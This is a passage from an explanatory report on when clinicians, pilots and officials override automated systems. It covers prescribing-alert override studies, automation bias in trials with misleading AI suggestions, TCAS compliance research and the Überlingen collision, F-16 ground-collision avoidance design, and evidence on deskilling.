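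Reviewers judged 85 (29.4%) of the 289 overrides that Cho and colleagues analysed to be appropriate. In most of these, the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the threshold, as with the woman whose clearance was 49. When physicians and nurse practitioners overrode alerts, reviewers judged 36% of the overrides appropriate for renewed prescriptions but only 5% for new ones. If a patient has taken a drug before, the prescriber has evidence that a general rule may not take into account.

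The definition of an appropriate alert also differs between studies. In Riyadh, two pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts and judged that 80% of the alerts and 79% of the overrides were appropriate. Both figures can be high because the pharmacists considered an alert appropriate if it followed the system's rule, even when the patient's circumstances justified overriding it. The Seoul reviewers required an alert to be relevant to the patient, which helps explain why they judged so few appropriate.

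Overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be linked to more harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that found 16.5 actual and potential injuries from drugs for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. However, reviewers may have judged an override more harshly if they could see in the chart that the patient had later come to harm.

### What the reason codes leave out

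The reasons doctors select for overriding an alert are weak evidence of why they did it. In Riyadh, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. They typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

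A more specific reason can still be hard to verify. Physicians and nurse practitioners in Boston most often said that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers upheld only 32% of these overrides and sometimes couldn't find supporting evidence in the chart. Reviewers upheld eight of the 20 overrides attributed to "new evidence", but on unrelated grounds. Either the patient's kidney function was near the threshold, or the prescriber had already tried a substitute or started with a minimum dose.

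"Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for overriding alerts in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. A doctor who selects it may accept the warning, keep the drug and order extra blood tests. That is close to a modification, although the software records an override. The reviewed studies did not confirm that doctors did the monitoring.

Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for drug-interaction, kidney and geriatric alerts when an override might harm the patient, because reviewers often found overrides of these types of alert inappropriate. Hard stops at the Boston practices would have blocked 204 inappropriate prescriptions in the reviewed sample, but also 85 appropriate ones. A hard stop based on the rule in the invented example would block about eight harmless orders for every harmful one. Hard stops therefore make most sense when the rule is rarely wrong, or when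 the harm would be much worse than a delay in treatment.

### Overrides that follow a patient's wishes

Poly and colleagues list "patient preference" as a reason only for overriding formulary alerts, which suggest replacing a drug with one on an approved list. A patient might prefer the original drug because it has milder side effects or is familiar. The list does not include a patient's goals of care, such as living as long as possible or staying comfortable near the end of life.

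Doctors may record values-based overrides under a broader reason. Suppose a dying patient asks for enough morphine to control her pain, and the software warns that combining it with her sedative could slow her breathing. She and her doctor both believe the warning but consider comfort more important, so the doctor overrides it. The doctor might select "benefit outweighs risk" as the reason, but so might another doctor who thinks the danger is too small to matter. A reviewer who checked only doses and test results could judge both overrides inappropriate and miss the difference between them.

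A prescriber in Riyadh typed an explanation that comes close to this kind of override. A patient was struggling because different prescriptions needed refilling at different times, so the prescriber provided them all that day. The explanation is about the patient's circumstances and doesn't dispute any medical fact in the alert. The records would not have shown this reason if the prescriber had only used the menu.

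### Following a wrong prediction

Clinicians who dismiss most alerts can still be too willing to follow an AI system's prediction. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

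All participants could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, and both the prediction and the notes.

Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare the quality of participants' concern ratings and are not rates of missed emergencies.

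Without AI, the participants easily handled some cases that were difficult for the algorithm, but they misjudged the same kind of case when they saw a misleading prediction, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain their mistakes. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed the notes even when the data contradicted the prediction.

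Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how much professional experience would help. Participants also couldn't examine the patients or ask a colleague, as a nurse on a ward could.

A trial with physicians found a similar weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors with AI training would still be misled when consulting the system was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. Some could consult correct suggestions from ChatGPT, and others could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of participants used the suggestions, and those whose suggestions contained errors scored significantly lower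 on diagnostic reasoning. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT would mislead doctors in practice.

AI help can improve diagnosis overall and still lead doctors into some mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) randomly assigned 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients to be held with or without an AI assistant. The 13 physicians could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

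When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Physicians who couldn't see it made the same mistake in 38.8%, so a match doesn't always mean that the doctor followed the assistant. The difference was not statistically significant, and measuring the risk would require a larger trial. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

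### Why alerts and predictions get different treatment

A prescribing alert usually appears after a doctor has chosen a drug, so following it means changing a decision. The Ohio State participants saw the prediction while they were still forming a view, which gave it more chance to anchor their judgment. Dismissing a soft-stop alert also takes little effort, whereas a clinician who rejects a prediction has to work out an alternative.

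Clinicians also learn different things from using alerts and predictions. Someone who sees mostly irrelevant alerts learns to expect the next one to be irrelevant too. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, the first ten suggestions were all correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* says the researchers did this to make the system credible before it started giving wrong answers. No experiment described here compared alerts and predictions for the same decisions, so it is unclear how much each of these differences matters.

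AI-generated alerts can still cause fatigue. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* (2020) describes AI-based warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses received many warnings about patients who were clearly not at risk, and the interruptions eventually wore them out. If a hospital instead used the same model to display a score beside every patient's name, nurses might rely on the score too much.

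Showing clinicians how reliable each AI answer is may help them decide when to reject it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general and case-specific information together, so it doesn't show which part helped. Physicians could also rely too heavily on the traffic light, which would mislead them whenever the other models made the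 same mistake as ChatGPT.

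## When do pilots disengage automation, and when must they obey it?

Airline pilots can switch off the autopilot when they judge it necessary, and regulators expect them to be able to fly without it. They have much less freedom when the collision-avoidance system instructs them to climb or descend. They must start to comply within seconds, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

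### From full automation to manual flight

An *autopilot* moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold or reach a chosen heading, altitude or route. An *autothrottle* adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. A *flight director* only displays cues on the pilot's main instrument that show how far to pitch or bank the aircraft, and the pilot can follow them by hand. On most airliners, a *flight management system* works out the route and speeds from a plan the crew enter before departure.

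A crew can take these jobs back a few at a time.

| Stage | What sets the path | What moves the flight controls | What sets engine power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Flight management system | Autopilot | Autothrottle |
| Selected targets | Pilot, by dialling in a heading or altitude | Autopilot | Autothrottle |
| Hand-flying with guidance | Flight director's cues | Pilot | Autothrottle or pilot |
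| Manual flight | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |

Suppose a controller gives a crew a new heading as they approach a busy airport. The crew can dial in the heading, which overrides the planned route and leaves the autopilot flying. This is quicker than reprogramming the flight management system, which would make them look down and type when they most need to watch their instruments.

If the aircraft does something the pilot doesn't understand, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and steer by the flight director. The flight director may be using the same mistaken settings as the autopilot, in which case the pilot can turn it off too.

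### Responsibility stays with the pilots

US guidance treats this equipment as tools. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) makes each pilot responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and where it should be going. Each must also be "fully capable" of flying it there by hand. One pilot at a time controls the flight path, and the circular counts that pilot as controlling the aircraft even when the autopilot is on. The other pilot monitors and should always be ready to intervene.

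A pilot who watches the autopilot descend too low is therefore as responsible as one who descends too low by hand. The circular warns airlines against policies that cover only the use of automation, because these can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the equipment.

To keep pilots capable of taking over, the FAA asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It says pilots should be able to use manual control, automation and mixtures of the two, and to choose between them as the situation changes. It also says instructors should avoid drilling the scripted actions and callouts of a manoeuvre so heavily that trainees lose track of where the aircraft is going.

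The circular is advice and doesn't bind airlines. It followed a 1996 FAA review that found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation, and the FAA says it drew on extensive study of accidents and incidents.

Pilots may disengage the autopilot to practice flying by hand, a reason that none of the five grounds for an override covers. A pilot who hand-flies an approach in good weather may have no complaint about the autopilot, and may even fly less smoothly than it would. The practice helps later if the autopilot fails and the pilot has kept the skill. Pilots can lose that skill, just as people in other professions can lose theirs.

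### The instruction a crew must follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision could occur. It first gives a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advisories so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

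According to the ACAS II Bulletin (2016), only a resolution advisory, not a traffic advisory, allows a crew to leave the path that a controller has assigned. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2013), recommended that flight manuals tell the pilot to "respond immediately" to a resolution advisory "unless doing so would jeopardize the safe operation of the aircraft". For instance, a crew could refuse to descend if the aircraft would hit a mountain. Crews must also tell the controller about the manoeuvre. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises them to return to their assigned altitude once the collision avoidance system announces that the conflict is over.

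International standards assume that a pilot will start to respond within five seconds. That leaves no time to ask the controller for an opinion.

### Why a controller's instruction comes second

A collision in 2002 showed what can happen when one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS. On the night of 1 July, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

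Either plan could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller didn't know that the cargo crew had received a TCAS advisory to descend, and the Russian crew couldn't see the other aircraft's advisory. When TCAS coordinates two advisories, each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its own. Overriding a prescribing alert is usually different, because a doctor can judge one patient's case without guessing what another doctor is about to do.

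Four months later, EUROCONTROL, which supports air traffic management across Europe, published a safety letter titled *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002). The letter warned that inappropriate responses seriously reduce the system's benefit, and told pilots to follow the advisory and notify the controller as soon as possible.

Crews have still made the same mistake. *TCAS RA Survey*, a page in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes a near miss over Switzerland in 2011. A controller's error had put an airliner and a small business jet on conflicting tracks. The business jet's crew received an advisory to climb but followed the controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both pilots of the business jet were experienced managers at their company, whose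 procedures required them to follow the advisory, and investigators found no explanation for why they didn't.

### How often pilots follow advisories

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, EUROCONTROL researchers Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied how common such failures are. They used a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft transmits a message to the ground when it receives an advisory, so they could compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next.

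The researchers examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not score 144 of these because the messages didn't specify the vertical speed the pilot had to avoid. They scored the rest in two ways, which gave very different results.

| Response | Method A, after 8 seconds | Method B, after 8 seconds | Method A, after 12 seconds | Method B, after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
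| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 17% | 28% |
| No response | not a category | 9% | not a category | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 11% | 11% |

Method A applies published guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the advisory requires, and does not account for how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending when the advisory appeared.

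Method B takes that starting speed into account. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, and the aircraft should then change its vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second (0.25 g, or a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity). After eight seconds, the aircraft has had three seconds to change speed.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the crew to level off. Its expected climb rate after eight seconds is

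2,100 − (3 × 483) = 651 feet per minute

Method B adds a tolerance of 300 feet per minute because radar measurements are imprecise. A crew still climbing at 900 feet per minute would therefore count as following the advisory, since they have slowed their climb about as quickly as anyone could expect. Method A can count the same crew as flying the opposite way, because they are still climbing after an instruction to stop.

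This example is typical of the study. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, and the aircraft in these cases were often climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" responses to these instructions were late rather than wrong. Opposite responses under Method A fell by half between 8 and 12 seconds. This fits that explanation, but the later figures exclude advisories that had already ended.

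But Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction by more than 300 feet per minute since the advisory began, so its 1% can exclude aircraft that were moving the wrong way. If a crew descending at 1,000 feet per minute are told to climb and simply carry on descending, Method B records "no response". For advisories to climb, Method A found 26 opposite responses out of 148. Method B found only 4, and 35 crews who hadn't responded.

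The totals for Method B also leave out some of the shorter instructions to level off. Adding them back from the study's more detailed tables makes little difference, still giving 55% followed and 1% opposite.

Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many responses as opposite, but they think recordings from the aircraft themselves are needed to decide which method is better. For a safety inspector assessing the pilot, Method B is fairer because it doesn't require a manoeuvre that the aircraft had no time to complete. Method A better reflects the immediate danger, since an aircraft still descending toward another is a threat even if its pilot reacted promptly.

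### The advisories that matter most

By both methods, pilots were worst at following instructions to climb or descend. They followed 24% of these after eight seconds by Method A and 31% by Method B, compared with 43% and 63% of instructions to level off. Crews flying level did especially badly. By Method B, only 2 of the 38 who had to start a climb or descent were following the instruction after eight seconds, and 24 had made no measurable response.

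Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the later advisories that strengthened or reversed the first one. TCAS issues these when the first manoeuvre isn't working, so pilots have the least time to respond to them.

Wrong responses seem to reduce the distance between aircraft, though the study contained few close encounters. Using Method A, Michalski and Drozdowski looked at aircraft that passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When crews followed an instruction to descend, they passed 407 feet from the other aircraft on average (four cases). When they did the opposite, they passed within 60 feet on average (two cases). Responses to instructions to level off showed no clear pattern.

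Pilots get too few advisories to tire of them the way doctors tire of alerts. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, calculated from the first version of the data that an advisory occurs about once every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years.

Pilots may still regard some kinds of advisory as false alarms. An aircraft climbing quickly toward its assigned altitude can trigger an instruction to level off if another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet above that altitude, even though the controller has separated them correctly. The crew know they were about to level off anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots in this position often wait until they reach their assigned altitude before responding.

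### Seeing the other aircraft

An earlier survey asked pilots why they had failed to comply, which the radar study didn't examine. The survey was part of EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) and collected 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% of the pilots had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. According to SKYbrary, their answers suggest that pilots fail to follow around 11% of advisories.

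The survey's figure is far below the failure rate in the radar study by either method. The survey was voluntary, and a pilot who climbed too slowly may honestly remember having followed the instruction. By Method B, pilots did the opposite of the instruction or did not respond in about 10% of cases, which is close to the survey's figure. The match could be a coincidence, but pilots would be more likely to remember ignoring an instruction than obeying it weakly.

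The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on that sighting or avoid the aircraft by eye. Another 15% of the advisories not followed had ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% of cases the aircraft was close to the ground.

A pilot who relies on sight to override TCAS is claiming to have information the system lacks. That can justify a doctor's override of an algorithm, but aviation rules don't accept it as a reason to override TCAS. Pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft. In FlightGlobal's report on the radar study, IFALPA, the international pilots' association, warned them not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display.

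Overriding an advisory can be unsafe even when the crew is watching the right aircraft. In another incident in 2011 described by SKYbrary, a controller cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend toward a Thomas Cook 757. The Finnair crew received an advisory to climb but didn't follow it, and later reported that they had kept the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had obeyed their advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending. TCAS then had to instruct the Thomas Cook crew to reverse and climb.

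The strict rule will sometimes make a crew manoeuvre when they could have passed safely. Such a manoeuvre does little harm compared with a collision, so the rule can be right even if most of the advisories it covers turn out to be unnecessary. EASA has also asked the holders of approved TCAS designs to check whether their manuals let pilots rely on seeing the other aircraft.

The rules allow pilots not to follow an advisory in some cases, and SKYbrary counts about 38% of the failures in the survey as potentially legitimate. Some pilots were too close to terrain, had a more urgent warning or were flying an aircraft that couldn't perform the manoeuvre. In other cases the advisory was false, ended too soon or appeared while aircraft were using closely spaced runways.

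### Switching advisories off

Crews can also turn off resolution advisories in advance by switching the system to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Pilots sometimes do this briefly when landing alongside another aircraft on a parallel runway, to avoid resolution advisories about an aircraft they are already watching.

Michalski and Drozdowski looked for longer use of this mode at higher altitudes, where it is normally allowed only after certain failures. They found it on 696 of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, or 0.6%. They believe most of these crews selected the mode by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the display still shows surrounding traffic. On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), the system was switched off, out of service or not installed. Some of these crews had no choice, since airlines may fly for a limited number of days with a broken unit.

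Better training could improve responses when the system is on, since the survey found that pilots respond better to real advisories if their simulator sessions include unannounced ones. Manufacturers can also automate part of the task. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes functions that help prevent unnecessary alerts and that connect TCAS to the autopilot and flight director. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the aircraft can comply without action from a distracted or startled crew, though they can still disconnect the autopilot.

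### Designing a system that pilots will leave on

The US Air Force went further with a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots can switch the system off, so its designers had to make sure pilots would want to keep it on. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the designers did this.

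Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or pass out in a hard turn. Earlier systems sounded a warning, but an unconscious pilot can't respond, and frequent false alarms made pilots trust the warnings less. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System instead rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

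The designers followed three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

The collision-avoidance system's design puts avoiding collisions last, below the mission, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting deliberate low flying. A system that could stop 98% of crashes, but that pilots used for only half of their flying, would stop about 49% if the risk were the same throughout. The design therefore accepts that the system might miss some crashes in order to keep pilots using it for the others.

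To apply the second rule, the designers needed to know when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot. They measured time rather than height above the ground, which earlier systems had used. Height is a poor guide because a pilot flying level 100 metres above a plain may be safe, while one in a steep dive at several times that height may already be too low to pull up.

Test pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used these flights to work out the *nuisance budget*, the time between the moment when a pilot would stop considering an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

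*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that the system takes over 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up. A pilot with ten seconds left therefore has 8.5 seconds to act first. A pilot who was awake and knew where the ground was would normally have done so. Because the system takes over only when the pilot has probably lost the ability to judge the danger, the pilot and the system have little to disagree about.

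The same researchers studied what 15 experimental test pilots thought of the system, using an online survey and interviews of up to an hour. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. They said the system didn't act sooner than they would have themselves. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and the recovery resembled the one they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the cockpit display move together as a recovery approaches, so the pilots could tell when the system was about to act.

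The pilots trusted the system partly because they trusted the people behind it. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers and managers, and some said this had given them confidence before they ever flew with the system. The stock allocators at Tapestry were similarly reassured that colleagues had helped develop their model.

The interviews are limited evidence about ordinary fighter pilots because all 15 pilots interviewed had flown the system during its development and were born in the United States. Their comments about trust also don't show how often pilots in operational squadrons leave the system on.

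Pilots can switch the system off in advance or override an automatic recovery after it has begun. The override protects a pilot from a recovery that starts at the wrong moment. But a disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is level and override a recovery that would have saved it.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that some will fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them, and may use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. That would be misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. The system's supporters may have made this more likely by presenting it as an improvement in combat as well as in safety. They did so because, as Koltai and colleagues report, some decision-makers believed good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need it, and combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems.

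## How far do the medical and aviation comparisons carry?

Pilots, doctors and officials all override software, but under very different conditions. The table compares typical decisions in each setting. The last column covers jobs such as setting bail, screening reports of child abuse and stocking shops.

| | Cockpit | Clinic | Administration and management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Seconds for a collision advisory, often minutes for other choices | Seconds for a prescribing alert, minutes to days for a diagnosis | Minutes for a phone referral, days or weeks for stock or benefits |
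| **Agreement on the goal** | Almost complete | Usually high, but patients can have their own priorities | Often disputed |
| **Feedback** | Fast and usually clear | Often delayed, and hard to separate from the illness | Slow, and often missing for the option nobody chose |
| **False alarms** | Few advisories, though some are unnecessary | Very common among prescribing alerts | Depends on the cut-off and on what counts as false |
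| **Who bears the harm** | Passengers and the crew | Mainly the patient | Mainly the person judged, or the public |
| **Whether others rely on compliance** | Yes, when two aircraft receive matching advisories | Rarely for one prescription, more often in a team | Rarely in one case, though equal treatment depends on many |
| **Records of reasons** | Recorders capture actions, and investigators ask for reasons after an incident | Menus of reasons, which doctors often skip | Anything from a required reason to none |

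Aviation learns from its mistakes more easily than the other fields do. Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, points out that aircraft accidents are rare, highly visible and often deadly, so they lead to exhaustive investigations and public reports. Hospitals have no equivalent of a flight recorder and routinely collect little data relevant to safety, as Macrae and Stewart (2019) note in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*

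Each column also covers many kinds of work, so it is safer to compare particular tasks than whole professions. Macrae and Stewart describe healthcare as perhaps 20 different industries and warn against treating aviation as nothing but pilots flying planes. Maintenance engineers diagnose complicated faults and often work alone, which may make them a better match for family doctors than pilots are. James Rogers, an anaesthetist in Bristol, calls even the most popular comparison, between giving an anaesthetic and flying an aircraft, "dubious".

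### Fixing the warnings and the rules

If most of a system's warnings are false, people who ignore them are responding sensibly to what they have seen, and retraining will achieve little until the warnings improve. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system accepted this and measured how early an automatic recovery had to start for pilots to find it annoying.

Sometimes the form of a warning causes the annoyance. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. It reports that some doctors find the accompanying sound disturbing but don't mind the visual box. A hospital could turn off the sound without changing what the software detects.

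False alarms are harder to reduce in child protection than in medicine or aviation, because people may disagree about which alarms were false. If an investigator finds no abuse but arranges childcare for an exhausted parent, one supervisor might call the visit needless and another a success. The agency has to decide what an investigation is for before it can count its false alarms.

The aviation industry also decides in advance which rules are binding. No airliner has every part working all the time, so airlines keep a *minimum equipment list* of the faults a plane is allowed to fly with. Macrae and Stewart say the list can run to more than 400 pages. A typical entry allows a flight with one item broken if two others work and the crew avoid a certain manoeuvre. Regulators set the core requirements, manufacturers document them and airlines build them into their procedures, so a crew with a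 delayed flight doesn't have to invent a standard at the gate.

A hospital could similarly have its software block a tenfold overdose but leave most drug interactions to the doctor. Macrae and Stewart are unsure how far this approach could go in surgery, where about 20% of procedures start with some equipment missing and a strict list might delay them.

Allegheny County's "mandatory screen-in" label shows the problem with being vague about whether a recommendation is binding. The label sounds like a binding rule, but supervisors could override it. The county could have enforced the rule or called it a default.

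### Practising without the system

An override is only useful if the person can do the job without the software. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through long reliance on technology. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, an opinion article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) warn that medicine could repeat aviation's experience of deskilling. The team consists of eye doctors and researchers from Britain, Germany and Austria, and three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department.

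Some writers describe a vicious circle in which automation erodes people's skills, which makes more automation necessary. Their main example is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the autothrottle to hold their speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly, so the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. On this account, the pilots failed to monitor the automation, which is different from forgetting how to fly. Practice at hand-flying might not have helped them unless it also taught them to watch their speed.

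Ong and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and require a minimum amount of unaided practice.
- Teach trainees to reason independently before giving them AI tools.
- Agree on what clinicians need to know about AI, including how it fails.
- Run regular simulations in which the AI goes wrong, and take it away without warning from time to time.
- Make sure clinicians understand a system well enough to know when to stop using it.

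The simulations follow the example of airlines, whose pilots must spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years under European Union rules. The last recommendation comes from a rule that pilots should reduce automation step by step, or switch it off, when they no longer understand what it is doing. Ong and colleagues see a parallel in anaesthesia machines that adjust a patient's drugs automatically. The anaesthetist has to know the machine's limits and take over if the patient's condition moves outside them.

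They concede that the fields differ. Patients vary more than standardised aircraft do, and they make their own choices, while passengers are mostly passive. Aviation also has well-funded central bodies that oversee safety, whereas oversight in healthcare is more fragmented. Generative AI adds another difference, because pilots may not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind exceeds a certified limit, but a language model can give a confident wrong answer with no sign that it has reached the limit of its competence. They therefore offer aviation as a source of principles to adapt, not as a blueprint.

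### Evidence that doctors lose skills

The strongest evidence of deskilling in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. The review reports that after experienced doctors began using AI routinely, the rate at which they found *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. It treats the drop as a signal of deskilling rather than proof, because comparing two periods can't rule out the effect of other changes between them.

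Pedersen and colleagues then found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

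The less experienced doctors appeared to keep some of their improvement, but the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three doctors who had found polyps less often than the group average did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. The less experienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Their results are also too uncertain to rule out a real fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

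The studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws a system more than one that keeps it. A doctor who has to override AI during a working day is still using it, as the Polish doctors were.

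A hospital would struggle to spot deskilling in an individual doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the 5% significance level, it would need more than 800 of the doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the change and as many from after it. No doctor in the Norwegian study performed more than 325 in any phase. Hospitals that follow the first recommendation would therefore need to pool results across a department or use test cases with known answers.

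Training without AI also has a drawback. In the Norwegian study, only the less experienced doctors clearly benefited from the software, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. Ong and colleagues would make trainees wait until they have basic skills. The two positions may be compatible, since every doctor in the Norwegian study had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. But if a hospital withholds the software for longer, its trainees may miss polyps that the software would have helped them find.

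Officials can also practise without software. Allegheny's screeners got some practice by accident, when referrals came through without a score. A county could hide the score for a small random share of calls and see whether its staff still gathered the facts they needed.

### When other people depend on compliance

The case for forbidding pilots to override a collision advisory depends on what the other aircraft's crew will do, not on whether the software makes better decisions than the pilots.

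Suppose the collision-avoidance system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Let *q* be the probability that the other crew obeys, and assume that it otherwise does the opposite. If the first crew also obeys, the aircraft move in opposite directions with probability *q*. If the first crew reverses its own instruction, they do so with probability 1 − *q*. Obeying is therefore safer whenever

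*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/2

If *q*, the probability that the second crew obeys, is 0.9, the aircraft separate 90% of the time when the first crew obeys and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A crew might correctly believe that the opposite plan would have been slightly better, but it can't arrange that plan with the other crew in a few seconds. A strict rule raises *q*, which gives every crew a stronger reason to obey. The calculation assumes that both aircraft can carry out their instructions, so the rule still needs its exception for a crew that would hit a mountain by obeying.

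Few other decisions have this structure, though ambulance dispatch comes close. If software sends one ambulance to a heart attack and another to a car crash, and the second crew decides that the heart attack is more urgent and goes there instead, nobody goes to the crash. But the crew can usually radio the dispatcher, who can send someone else. It is therefore reasonable to require crews to report a change of plan, but not to forbid them from making one.

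An override can also affect others when a company is dividing up scarce stock. An allocator who sends 20 extra handbags to one shop takes them from another, but the company normally has time to recalculate. In a hospital, a nurse may wrongly assume that a doctor has followed a warning and stopped a drug, but a clear note in the patient's record will usually correct that assumption before it does harm.

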